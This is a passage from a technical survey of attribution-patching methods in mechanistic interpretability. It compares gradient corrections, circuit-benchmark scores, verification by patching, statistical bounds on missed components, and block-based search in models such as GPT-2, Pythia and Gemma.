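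Like RelP, GIM also treats the normalization factor as constant. It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals: queries by keys, attention weights by values, and the two branches of a gated MLP. Edin and colleagues illustrate the halving with an input of 3 that produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, so their product is 180. Setting the input to 0 removes 180, but the gradient predicts a loss of 360 because it counts the change once through the query and once through the key. Halving corrects this, but if a patch changes only the query, the gradient's prediction of 180 is already right, and GIM reduces it to 90.

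Both changes can therefore improve a circuit while making individual patch effects less accurate. In Zhang and Wang's tests, GIM was significantly worse than the plain estimate on the five largest heads in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the error rose from 18% to 55%. GIM lowered the median error over all heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6%, but accuracy matters more on the few important heads than on the many unimportant ones.

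### Results on circuit benchmarks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from Mueller and colleagues, scores a method by the circuits it finds. It tests circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of a model's edges, replaces everything outside each circuit with corrupted activations, and computes faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{M}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component patched. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model. The benchmark then computes two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better.

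CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out components favouring the wrong answer can outperform the full model. A high CPR therefore shows that a method finds components that help with the task. CMD is better for judging whether a circuit reproduces what the model does.

The table gives CPR on the public test set. GPT-2 and Qwen here are the small versions, with 0.1 and 0.5 billion parameters. MCQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects.

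| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen2.5, IOI | Qwen2.5, MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, embeddings interpolated | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Five-step HVP, each edge separately | 2.24 | 1.76 | 1.33 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.23 | 1.88 | 1.22 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

Across all 11 model-task combinations, GIM averaged 2.13 and EAP-IG 1.56. On CMD, Edin and colleagues found that GIM was only comparable to EAP-IG, so the evidence for GIM is mainly that it separates helpful components from harmful ones.

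Exact patching did worse than EAP-IG on both Qwen tasks. On IOI, its CMD was 0.49, against 0.02 for EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it was slow, and single-edge effects may not predict what happens when many edges change together. The HVP results favour the first reason, because a five-step HVP for a separate edge also estimates a single-edge effect, yet it scored well on both tasks.

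Zhang and Wang found that this HVP version beat both EAP and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD in five of six settings. In the sixth, IOI in Gemma-2-2B, its CPR was 2.15, compared with 3.29 for EAP-IG.

The 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task, an open competition using MIB, compared more methods on a private test set. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a hybrid ensemble had the strongest CPR. The ensemble averages the scores from EAP, two forms of EAP-IG and a learned edge mask that starts from the EAP-IG scores. On IOI in GPT-2, its CPR was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG.

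One entry changed how edges are selected and had especially strong CMD scores. It resampled the training prompts, discarded edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign, and reserved part of the circuit for edges with positive effects. Its CMD was 0.01 on IOI in Qwen but 0.45 on MCQA in Llama-3.1-8B, much worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. These results suggest that combining methods and removing unstable edges can improve a circuit as much as a more accurate gradient can.

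### Ranking heads without corrupted prompts

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) scores components without corrupted prompts. It takes gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations. The method uses 100 examples of a task, each with five paraphrases, and averages the gradients over the paraphrases so that the effects of wording tend to cancel. Within each layer's attention or MLP block, a singular value decomposition finds the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in these gradients. A head scores highly if it carries a large share of those directions and the block's gradients point the same way across examples.

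On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting head rankings were about as good as those from EAP and EAP-IG, and sometimes better. On IOI, all ten top-ranked heads belonged to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand, as did the top ten from EAP-IG. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients, without the decomposition, did little better than ranking them at random.

The researchers tested the method only on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. It ranks whole heads and MLP weight matrices but doesn't give the size of any patch effect, and it still needs a metric that compares a right answer with a wrong one. So far, it is most useful for checking whether a ranking depends on the choice of corrupted prompt.

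### Comparing the corrections

The costs below are for one prompt pair unless stated otherwise.

| Method | What it targets | Cost | Suitable unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attribution patching | Effect of one patch | 2 forward passes, 1 backward | Heads, neurons after activation |
| Query-key fix | Saturated attention | Under 2 extra forward passes | Queries and keys |
| GradDrop | Cancellation between layers | 1 extra backward pass per layer | Heads and neurons, as a prefilter |
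| Integrated gradients, one component at a time | Effect of one patch | Several passes per component | None, since patching is cheaper |
| EAP-IG | Share of a joint effect | About 5 forward and backward passes | Edges |
| HVP, one component at a time | Curvature | 2 backward passes per component and step | None, since patching is cheaper |
| HVP, all components together | Curvature, including interactions | 2 backward passes per step | Edges, heads |
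| RelP | Normalization and activation functions | Same as plain attribution patching | MLP outputs, residual stream |
| GIM | Redundancy and joint effects | Same as plain attribution patching | Edges |
| Spectral method | Patterns shared across paraphrases | About 500 forward and backward passes per task | Heads, when corrupted prompts are hard to write |

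## Screening with gradients and verifying by patching

Patching every component takes too much compute, and gradient estimates are often inaccurate for the most important heads, so the usual compromise is to use the estimates to choose which components to patch. Kramár and colleagues call the patching step verification, and their procedure is as follows.

1. Estimate the effect of every component on every prompt pair.
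2. Average the absolute estimates over the prompt pairs and sort the components from largest to smallest.
3. Patch the components one at a time from the top of the list and record the measured effects.
4. Stop when the budget runs out, and rank the patched components by their measured effects.

False positives from the gradient screen do little harm. They rank near the top of the list, so the researcher soon patches them, measures a small effect and discards them. Checking each one takes one forward pass per prompt pair. A false negative ranks too low to be patched, and the researcher can't tell from the results that it was missed. Only patching everything would be sure to find it, and the screen is meant to avoid that.

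For this reason, Kramár and colleagues focused on reducing false negatives and did not measure how common false positives are. But checking false positives still uses up patches. If 200 of them rank above an important component and there are only 150 patches to run, that component is missed too.

### The cost of verified recall

Kramár and colleagues compare prefilters by counting the forward passes needed to patch all K components with the largest true effects, including the compute for the estimates. They call this the cost of verified recall. The ideal is an oracle that knows the true order and so needs only K passes.

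In Zhang and Wang's results for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on IOI, the ten heads with the largest estimates include eight of the true top ten. The top 15 by estimate include 14 of the true top 15, the top 20 include 19 of the true top 20, and the top 26 include 25 of the true top 26. The head missing from the last three sets is head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11), the underestimated head described earlier, which ranks 27th by estimate. The number of passes per prompt pair can be calculated from these figures, counting four passes for the estimates.

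| Heads sought (K) | Oracle | Finding all K | Finding 90% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 31 | at most 19 |
| 20 | 20 | 31 | at most 24 |
| 26 | 26 | 31 | at most 30 |

In every row, a single false negative, L4H11, determines how much compute full recall requires. If the target is 90% recall, the search can leave L4H11 out, which saves the most compute when K is small.

The cost of verified recall can be used to evaluate methods, but not to decide when to stop patching. Only someone who has already patched all 144 heads knows that the search was complete after the 27th patch. A researcher who stopped at 26, the size of the hand-traced IOI circuit, would have missed the seventh most important head without knowing it.

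Kramár and colleagues give each method a single score by dividing the compute it needs to find the top K components by the compute the oracle needs, then taking a geometric mean over K with weight 1/K. With this weighting, the range from K = 1 to 10 counts about as much as the range from 10 to 100. The weighting also penalizes methods that need a large fixed amount of compute whatever the value of K. In the 36-layer model Pythia-12B, for example, GradDrop's extra backward passes take about as much compute as 72 forward passes. That is far more than finding the single largest component should take, but it hardly matters when searching for the top thousand.

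### Results on Pythia

Kramár and colleagues measured these compute requirements in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested neurons on the earlier prompt about Barcelona's country and attention on an IOI prompt, treating each head's query, key, value and output as separate nodes. Pythia-12B has 737,280 neurons, so patching all of them at the seven tokens of the Barcelona prompt takes about 5.2 million passes. Searching in random order would take half of those passes, on average, just to find the most important neuron.

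For both kinds of node, attribution patching found the top nodes in fewer passes than any of the searches without gradients. AtP\*, which adds the query-key fix and GradDrop, improved on it. When the target was 90% of the top nodes instead of all of them, AtP\*'s remaining false negatives were a small minority. The extra passes needed to find every top node are therefore due to a few badly underestimated nodes, as in the GPT-2 example.

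The AtP\* paper also tested two sets of prompts: the 120 IOI pairs for attention nodes, and a set for neurons in which the model has to choose between "a" and "an". Attribution patching still worked well, especially with the query-key fix. GradDrop helped less, since averaging over prompts already reduces cancellation. The paper recommends AtP\* for a single prompt pair. For a set of prompts, it recommends the query-key fix for attention nodes and plain attribution patching for neurons.

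With many prompts, verification takes far more compute than estimation. Estimating all effects on 120 pairs takes the equivalent of about 480 forward passes, whereas patching 1,024 nodes on each pair takes 122,880. Improving the ranking can therefore be worthwhile even if it takes a lot of compute. In Pythia-12B, GradDrop reduces total compute if it lets the researcher stop patching at least 72 nodes earlier.

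Some nodes that look like false positives across a set of prompts have real effects on a few of those prompts. Kramár and colleagues saw nodes that responded to only one name in IOI. Such a node has a small average effect but a large effect on prompts with that name. Keeping the effect for each prompt, as well as the average, makes these cases visible.

### A score for unreliable estimates

A rule that patches the K largest estimates is bound to miss heads like L4H11 unless K is large. An alternative is to look for estimates that are likely to be wrong. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score for this, where a high score means an unreliable estimate:

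$$\tilde{R}(n) = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat{I}(n)|}$$

The score is the size of the second-order Taylor term relative to the gradient estimate. A score of 0.1 means including that term would change the estimate by about 10%, and a score near 1 means it could double the estimate or cancel it.

L4H11 has an estimate of 0.174 and a second-order term of 0.230, so its score is 1.32, well above Zhang and Wang's threshold of 0.3. The actual error is 0.591, or 3.4 times the estimate, so the score understates the problem. It is still adequate for screening, because it is only used to decide whether the head is worth patching.

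The saturated attention weight from the earlier example scores about 3.5 (0.060 divided by 0.017), although adding the second-order term barely improved its estimate. A high score can therefore be a good reason to patch a component even when the second-order correction barely helps.

Zhang and Wang tested how well the score identified bad estimates, defined as those with relative errors above 50%, among 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen bad estimate had a 70% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen good one, compared with 50% for a random score. At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged about 1,440 estimates (40%). About 520 of those (36%) were bad. They included 89% of all the bad estimates, and the score missed the other 60 or so.

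These figures also imply that the score orders the flagged estimates badly. If their order were random, the AUC would be at least 0.75, so the highest scores must belong disproportionately to good estimates. On this model, it is therefore safer to patch everything above the threshold than to start with the highest score and stop partway.

Most of the false alarms probably come from components that hardly matter. Zhang and Wang divided the components into quartiles by the size of the change in activation, and separately by the size of the true effect. With either division, the AUC was above 0.97 in every model outside the smallest quartile. Only the first division is useful in practice, because the true effect is unknown before patching. A researcher could ignore flags on components whose activation barely differs between the two prompts.

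### Correcting only the flagged components

Zhang and Wang estimate every component's effect, then apply the Hessian correction only to components with a high score. On IOI in GPT-2 small, correcting the heads with scores above 0.1 kept 97% of the gain from correcting every head and used 28% of the compute.

That saving is of limited use because the numerator of the score is twice the size of the correction, so anyone who has computed a component's score already has its corrected estimate. The workflow also makes sense only if a single calculation gives the scores for all heads, since a separate Hessian-vector product for each head takes more compute than patching. The researcher can then use a more accurate method on the flagged heads, such as a five-step correction or patching.

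The amount of patching avoided also depends a lot on the threshold. In another test, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 7% of components in Pythia-410M, 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% in Gemma-2-2B. Correcting only those reduced the median error by 10%, 24% and 30%, whereas correcting every head in these models reduced it by 72% to 90%. The 7% for Pythia-410M is hard to reconcile with the 40% in the accuracy test, which used the same model and threshold, although the two tests may have covered different mixes of heads and neurons. Because the share flagged at 0.3 varies so much, counting the flagged components first helps in deciding how much patching to do.

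### Learning from the errors of patched components

Patching a component shows its true effect and the error in its gradient estimate. GUIDED-AP (Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) uses these errors to improve the estimates for components that are not patched. It relies on errors in the same layer often having the same sign on a single prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of a layer's neuron errors had the same sign in about half of the prompt-layer pairs.

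A layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons, and the standard budget is 256 patches per layer.

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching and sort the neurons by absolute estimate.
2. Divide the sorted list into eight groups of 1,792 and draw eight neurons at random from each. These 64 neurons are the pilot.
3. Patch the pilot neurons, subtract each estimate from the measured effect, and take the median of the 64 errors.
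4. Patch the 192 neurons outside the pilot with the largest absolute estimates.
5. Use the measured effects for the 256 patched neurons, and add the median error to the estimates of the other 14,080.

If the median error is −0.0002, for example, an unpatched neuron with an estimate of 0.0010 ends up at 0.0008.

The pilot has to cover the whole list. Zhang and colleagues tried using all 256 patches on the largest estimates and shifting the remaining estimates by the median error of those 256. The table shows the resulting errors relative to patching the 256 largest without shifting the others.

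| Method | IOI | Factual recall | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the largest, no shift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Patch the largest, shift the rest by their median error | 1.93 | 0.97 | 1.80 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

On two of the three tasks, the shift without a pilot nearly doubled the error. Neurons with large estimates have larger and less typical errors, so they don't predict the other neurons' errors well. On IOI, shifting by the pilot's mean error rather than its median reduced the gain from 17% to 5%, because a few large errors can pull the mean far from the typical value.

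At equal runtime on Gemma-2-9B, GUIDED-AP had a lower average error than ordinary verification, by 17% on IOI, 26% on factual recall and 20% on agreement. On Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the reductions ranged from 11% to 24%.

But both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The gain comes from thousands of small estimates, which were already fairly accurate in total. The next table shows this for IOI on a subset of the prompts, giving the sum of the absolute errors as a percentage of the sum of the absolute effects.

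| Method, IOI in Gemma-2-9B | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Patch the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Patch the largest AtP\* estimates | 1.29% | 3.5 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Patch every neuron | 0% | 125 |

GUIDED-AP is therefore more useful for studying the overall distribution of effects than for finding a circuit's main components. Even then, it isn't always faster than ordinary verification. On IOI, ordinary verification needed 2,416 patches per layer to bring the error down to 1% and took 7.9 times as long as GUIDED-AP. On agreement, it needed only 32 patches and took about a third as long as GUIDED-AP. On factual recall, GUIDED-AP's error was 1.2%, above the 1% target.

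Part of the shared error may be numerical. Every effect is calculated by subtracting the same clean score, so a rounding error in that score shifts all of them equally. When Zhang and colleagues rescored the results with more precise arithmetic in the model's final step, GUIDED-AP's advantage fell from 17% to 10% on IOI, but only from 26% to 23% on factual recall.

### Reusing errors on new prompts

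Zhang and colleagues also tried to learn each attention head's errors from some prompts and apply them to others. They made 1,600 patches on 50 calibration prompts and recorded the error of each estimate. A head's mean error can then correct its average estimate over a new set of prompts without further patching.

The table shows how this changed the error of the average effects on 100 new prompts. Neither result for agreement is statistically reliable.

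| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | −75% | −79% |
| Subject-verb agreement | −19% | −25% |
| IOI | +5% | +52% |

The correction works very well on factual recall, the task where plain estimates were worst in Zhang and Wang's tests, but it made the averages much worse on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias. The calibration step patches heads where their estimates are largest, so a head's recorded errors may come from prompts on which it behaves unusually. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the head's true mean error and is less than twice as large. If the true mean error is 0.10, a correction of 0.25 leaves an error of −0.15.

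The recorded errors can also help choose which heads to patch on each new prompt. This requires the typical size of a head's error rather than its mean. If the error alternates between +0.3 and −0.3, its mean is zero, so the head's average estimate needs no correction, but the estimate for each prompt is still off by 0.3.

With 16 patches per prompt and a projected 10,000 prompts, learned selection lowered the error on IOI by 12% in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B. It also raised the error on factual recall by about a fifth in both models, because the largest estimates on that task already had the largest errors.

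Calibration also takes compute, so it is worthwhile only over enough prompts. Where learned selection helped, it took between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts to make up for the added compute, compared with patching the components with the largest estimates. Correcting the averages took about 500 to 2,700. Most of the studies described so far used tens or hundreds of prompts, and at that scale the same compute is better used to patch more components.

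### Prefilters without gradients

Kramár and colleagues also tested two prefilters that don't use gradients. In the first, they patched nodes in random blocks and then searched the blocks with the largest effects. In the second, they patched many random sets of nodes and compared the average result for sets with and without each node. Both methods took less compute than a random search but more than attribution patching. Kramár and colleagues recommend them for whole layers over long prompts, where there are many patches to make and gradient estimates may be poor. The block method is suitable for a single prompt pair, and the random sets for many pairs.

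Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, use pruning, a family of methods for shrinking models by removing their less useful parts. Accelerated path patching (APP) scores each attention head in two ways. The ordinary pruning score depends on the size of the weights and on the activations. The contrastive score multiplies the size of the weights by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations:

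$$|W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corr}} \rVert_2$$

Attribution patching multiplies the same kind of activation difference by a gradient, which measures how much the model's output depends on that activation. The contrastive score uses only the size of the weights in place of the gradient, so a head can score highly even if later layers don't use its output. APP keeps the heads that score highly on either measure and applies path patching to them.

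Across four models and five tasks, the prefilter removed 56% of the heads on average, and APP took 60% to 93% less time than full path patching. The time saved can exceed the share of heads removed because path patching tests pairs of heads, and keeping 44% of the heads leaves only about 19% of the pairs.

The prefilter also discards heads that path patching would have kept. APP recovered 52% to 78% of the heads in the full path-patching circuits, depending on the task. On IOI in GPT-2 Large, the prefilter kept 220 of 720 heads, but these included only 53% of the 193 heads in the full circuit. The final circuit had 48% of them and reproduced 68% of the model's logit difference, compared with 93% for the full circuit. Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that APP can't recover a head that the prefilter removed.

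However, low overlap doesn't always mean a worse circuit. On a task about gendered pronouns in GPT-2 Large, APP found only 34% of the original circuit's heads, but its 23 heads reproduced 80% of the logit difference, compared with 74% for the original 73. The original circuit, found by path patching, is therefore a questionable reference, since it evidently contained many heads that weren't needed for the task. The IOI result is stronger evidence that the missed heads mattered, because performance fell along with the overlap.

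APP's fixed cutoff is a disadvantage compared with the procedure of Kramár and colleagues, which gives the researcher a sorted list and so lets them keep patching if the measured effects are still large near the end of the budget. APP's search ends once the pruned set has been tested, regardless of the last measurements.

### When to skip verification

Kramár and colleagues accept skipping verification only if neither false negatives nor false positives are a serious concern. Skipping it is most justifiable when the conclusion is about a large set of neurons rather than any single neuron.

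In a recent example, Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. Patching each neuron separately for all 46 tasks would have taken at least 60,000 runs per model for each prompt pair used per task, and most tasks had about a thousand prompt pairs. Instead, they patched each task's whole set of neurons at once while running the model on each of the other tasks. This gave 2,070 pairs of tasks and took about a thirtieth as many runs. Arora and colleagues likewise tested the neurons of their Llama circuits as a set.

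A joint test gives direct evidence about the set. Han and colleagues found that accuracy fell much more on tasks in the same domain than on other tasks, and this result doesn't depend on any single estimate being accurate. They got similar results with cutoffs from 0.05% to 5%, and when they replaced the neurons' activations with zeros or averages.

Ablating the selected neurons together doesn't show which of them matter. If only 300 of the 1,311 neurons caused the whole drop in accuracy, the result would look the same as if all of them had contributed. The study's figures for the overlap between tasks are therefore less reliable than its ablation results, because the overlap counts every selected neuron equally. Zhang and colleagues found that estimation errors can recur across prompts of the same task. If they also recur across similar tasks, the same false positives could appear in both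 tasks' sets and inflate the overlap.

Han and colleagues defend the estimates by citing attribution patching's strong results on the MIB benchmark. Those results are weak support for ranking individual neurons, as the study does, because MIB's circuit scores measure how well sets of edges reproduce a model's behaviour. Plain edge attribution patching also did much worse than exact patching on some of the benchmark's tasks. The low error rates that Zhang and Wang found for neurons measured after the activation function are better support, because Han and colleagues measured neurons at the same point.

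Researchers have much less reason to skip verification for attention heads. Patching the top 30 heads of GPT-2 small on 50 prompt pairs takes 1,500 passes, or 15 seconds at 100 passes a second. Patching all 144 heads takes 72 seconds, so even the prefilter is unnecessary at this scale. A paper that names particular heads should therefore report their measured effects.

Patching only the components with the highest estimates misses false negatives, whatever the unit. To find them, a researcher also has to patch some components with low estimates, chosen either by a reliability score or at random. A random sample can also support a statistical bound on the false negatives that remain.

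Sampling is also a compromise when a set is too large to verify in full. Patching 100 randomly chosen neurons from a set of 1,311 would estimate the share of neurons with negligible effects to within about ten percentage points, using less than a tenth of the compute needed to patch them all.

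## Weighing missed and spurious components against compute

Verification identifies a spurious component with one extra pass per prompt pair, but being certain that no component was missed requires patching all of them. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues patch many components in the same run to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

### Patching random sets of components

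In subset sampling, each run patches a random set of components, including each component independently with the same small probability $q$. The estimate of a component's effect is the average result of the runs that patched it minus the average result of the runs that didn't.

Suppose components A, B and C have effects of −1.0, −0.3 and 0, and the effects add.

| Components patched | Measured effect |
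|---|---|
| A and B | −1.3 |
| A and C | −1.0 |
| B and C | −0.3 |
| none | 0 |

The two sets with A average −1.15 and the two without it average −0.15, so A's effect is −1.0. The same four results give effects of −0.3 for B and 0 for C. Each run therefore provides evidence about every component, rather than only one as in ordinary patching.

These four sets balance perfectly, since B and C appear equally often with and without A. Random sets balance only approximately, and the imbalance adds noise. If effects add exactly, the standard error of each estimate on one prompt pair is

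$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{n'} I(n')^2}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs and the sum covers all the other components in the pool. A few large effects can dominate this sum. For example, 10,000 components with effects of 0.005 have squares that sum to 0.25. Adding one component with an effect of 1 raises the sum to 1.25, so the same precision takes five times as many runs. It therefore helps to verify the largest components first and leave them out of the random sets.

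The probability $q$ does not appear in the formula, but it matters when effects don't add. Kramár and colleagues analyse a model in which each pair of components has an interaction $\sigma$, the amount by which their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The estimate for component $n$ then has a bias of

$$q \sum_{n' \neq n} \sigma_{n,n'}$$

Small sets reduce this bias because they put fewer interacting components in the same run. Kramár and colleagues used probabilities of 1% and 3% after finding that larger values consistently did worse.

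A related method, COAR, ablates random sets of components by setting their weights to zero, then fits a linear regression to the results instead of comparing two averages. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) describes it for many kinds of models. A regression can account for which other components were in each set, so it may need fewer runs, but it also assumes that effects add.

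### A bound on what the screen missed

Kramár and colleagues use subset sampling to check the components that the screen left out.

1. Estimate all effects with gradients and set aside the K components with the largest estimates for verification.
2. Patch random sets of the remaining components.
3. For each remaining component, test the hypothesis that its effect is at least some threshold $\theta$ in size.
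4. Find the smallest $\theta$ at which the data reject that hypothesis for every remaining component.

The test is a one-sided Welch t-test, which compares the averages of two groups that can differ in size and spread. The null hypothesis is unusual. Most tests start from the assumption that there is no effect, and the data have to show that there is one. Here the test assumes that the screen missed something large, and the data have to show that it didn't. The test statistic is

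$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar{i}_+ - \bar{i}_-|}{\text{SE}}$$

where $\bar{i}_+$ and $\bar{i}_-$ are the average results of the sets with and without the component.

Suppose a neuron's two averages differ by 0.01, the standard error is 0.01, and $\theta$ is 0.04. Then $t = (0.04 - 0.01)/0.01 = 3$, and the p-value is about 0.001 if the neuron appeared in a few hundred sets. If the true effect were 0.04, a difference of 0.01 or less would turn up in about one in a thousand samples. The same data also give limits at other confidence levels, about 0.023 at 90%, 0.033 at 99% and 0.041 at 99.9%.

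The p-value for the whole set of remaining components is the largest of their individual p-values. The null hypothesis is that at least one component has an effect of $\theta$ or more. If it is true, that component's own test has at most a 1% chance of giving a p-value below 0.01. The largest p-value is below 0.01 only if all of them are, so the chance of wrongly concluding that every effect is smaller than $\theta$ is also at most 1%. No correction for the number of tests is needed, because every p-value has to be small. Such corrections matter when one small p-value among many counts as a discovery.

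But a large set still weakens the bound, because the component with the most misleading sample determines it. Verifying 1,024 of the 552,960 neuron nodes in GPT-2 small leaves 551,936 unverified. Even if none of these had any effect, the largest difference among their estimates would be about 4.8 standard errors, or 0.048 in this example. The 99% bound for the whole set would then be about 0.07 rather than 0.033. Lowering it to 0.04 would take roughly three times as many runs.

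Kramár and colleagues give two examples of these bounds for components outside the top 1,024 by AtP\* estimate. In the first, which used a single prompt pair, the screen had missed a component with a fairly large effect, and the bound fell close to the size of that effect fairly early. In the second, which used many prompt pairs, there was no large false negative, and the bound kept falling as the number of runs grew. A bound that stops falling is therefore a reason to suspect that the screen missed a component. The researcher can patch the components with the largest p-values individually, then calculate a new bound for the rest from fresh runs.

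The bound applies to the effect averaged over prompt pairs, so it allows larger effects on some of them. If a neuron responds to only one of six names that appear equally often, a bound of 0.07 on its average effect allows an effect of 0.42 on the prompts with that name. Effects of opposite sign can also cancel in the average, and Kramár and colleagues found that this happened often across their IOI prompts. The test assumes that the averages are roughly normal and not skewed. This tended to be true when they inspected the data, but they suggest that a bootstrap, which resamples the measured results, may be more reliable if the researcher has the extra compute to run it.

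Gradients alone don't provide a comparable guarantee. If a component's reliability score is below 0.3, the quadratic part of its error is less than 30% of its estimate, so a large missed effect would have to come from the cubic remainder. Zhang and Wang estimated a limit on that remainder by measuring curvature at three points along each patch. The limit held for 95% of component-prompt pairs in Gemma-2-2B, but only 82% in GPT-2. Calculating the limit also takes more compute than patching the component.

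### How interactions weaken the bound

With $q$ at 3%, each run on GPT-2 small patches about 16,600 of the 551,936 remaining neuron nodes at once. Additivity is a strong assumption for a patch of that size because very small interactions can add up. Suppose a missed neuron has an effect of 0.05 and its interactions with all the others sum to −1, an average of about −0.000002 each. The bias is 0.03 × −1 = −0.03, so the expected estimate is 0.02. With enough runs, the test would reject a threshold of 0.04, although the neuron's true effect is above it.

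Repeating the test with another value of $q$ can reveal this error. At 1%, the bias in the example shrinks to −0.01 and the expected estimate rises to 0.04. If the estimates change with $q$ by more than noise can explain, the effects don't add. When the interactions are all between pairs, the bias is proportional to $q$, so extending the line through the two estimates, 0.02 and 0.04, down to $q = 0$ recovers the true 0.05, although the extrapolated estimate is noisier.

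Measurements on attention heads give some support to the additivity assumption but also show where it fails. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ablating the three main name mover heads of the IOI circuit changed the model's margin for the right name by 0.28. Ablating them together with their backups changed it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 predicted by summing the eleven heads' individual effects. The effects of a random set of the same size were approximately additive. Subset sampling also uses random sets, but a result for eleven heads is weak evidence about thousands of neurons.

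Interactions do more harm when they have the same sign, because they don't average out. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measured the interactions in 36 pairs of IOI heads, where one head suppresses the repeated name and the other acts earlier in the same process. All were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, so each head mattered less once its partner was ablated. Most of these heads have large effects, so a good screen would remove them and their interactions from the random sets. Interactions among the many small components that remain are harder to check.

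Even a perfectly accurate bound would apply only to patching one component at a time. A thousand neurons that each have an effect of 0.005, far below a bound of 0.04, could together change the metric by 5 if their effects add.

### Searching by blocks

When gradient estimates may be unreliable, a researcher can search by patching alone. Kramár and colleagues' *Blocks* method randomly assigns components to blocks and patches each block as a whole. It then patches the components individually, block by block, from the block with the largest effect to the one with the smallest.

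Testing $N$ components in blocks of size $B$ takes $N/B$ passes, plus $B$ more for each block whose components are then tested individually. The table gives the number of passes for the neurons of GPT-2 small, assuming that ten important neurons are in ten different blocks and that those blocks rank first. The last column shows the typical combined effect of the other neurons in a block if each has an effect of 0.001 with a random sign.

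| Block size | Passes to test all blocks | Passes inside ten blocks | Total | Combined effect of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27,648 | 200 | 27,848 | 0.004 |
| 60 | 9,216 | 600 | 9,816 | 0.008 |
| 250 | 2,212 | 2,500 | 4,712 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 553 | 10,000 | 10,553 | 0.032 |

A block size of about 250 takes the fewest passes here, but it can hide moderate effects. A neuron with an effect of 0.02 would usually stand out in a block of 20, but the other neurons in a block of 250 could easily cancel it. The search would then open that block late or not at all. In general, the total number of passes is smallest when $B$ is close to $\sqrt{N/k}$, where $k$ is the number of blocks to open, so the best size depends on how many components matter, which the researcher doesn't know beforehand.

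Hierarchical search divides large blocks into smaller ones, so it doesn't commit to one size. If only one component had any effect, the search would repeatedly patch each part of the current block and continue with the part that changed the output. With $B$ parts at each level, this takes about $B \log_B N$ passes. For 552,960 neurons, that is about 38 passes with two parts, 36 with three and 57 with ten. Kramár and colleagues used three parts because that requires the fewest passes.

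Thirty-six passes is a best case, because real models have many components with small effects. A block near the top of the hierarchy can contain thousands of them, and their combined effect can hide that of an important component. The method never gives a small block a higher priority than the larger block it came from. If an important component's effect cancels out at the top, the search reaches it only after opening the blocks that seemed more promising.

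*ApproxBrain* (2026) addresses a similar choice in models built from maps of the connections in brains. It uses a splitting method when a few necessary neurons are hidden among thousands of inert ones, and a broader search when the behaviour is distributed. It also warns that coarse screening can permanently exclude a distributed circuit. Language models may well contain both kinds of structure, so finding a few strong components by splitting is weak evidence that the behaviour depends only on them.

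With many prompt pairs, another option is Kramár and colleagues' *Iterative* method, which patches each component on one prompt pair, ranks the results, verifies the highest-ranked components on all the pairs, and then repeats the process. For the 2,160 head nodes of a 15-token prompt and 120 prompt pairs, one round would take 2,160 passes to rank the nodes and about as many again to verify the top 18, compared with 259,200 for a full sweep. The method works best for components with large effects on most prompts, since one pair could easily miss the others.

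Searching without gradients is mainly useful for whole layers. Patching the MLP output of every layer at every position in a 48-layer model takes 49,152 passes for a 1,024-token prompt. Patching these outputs in blocks of 60 would reduce this to about 1,420 passes if the outputs in ten blocks then had to be patched individually. But layer effects can be far from additive, as the window patches in Llama-3.2-1B showed. A block can then have a large effect even though no single layer inside it does, and in that case the joint effect is the result to report.

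### A budget for GPT-2 small

For neurons, screening saves enough compute that a researcher can also check for missed components. The table shows the number of forward passes for the 15-token IOI prompt, with the gradient estimates counted as four passes per prompt pair.

| Step | 1 prompt pair | 50 prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Patch all 552,960 neuron nodes | 552,960 | 27,648,000 |
| Estimate every effect | 4 | 200 |
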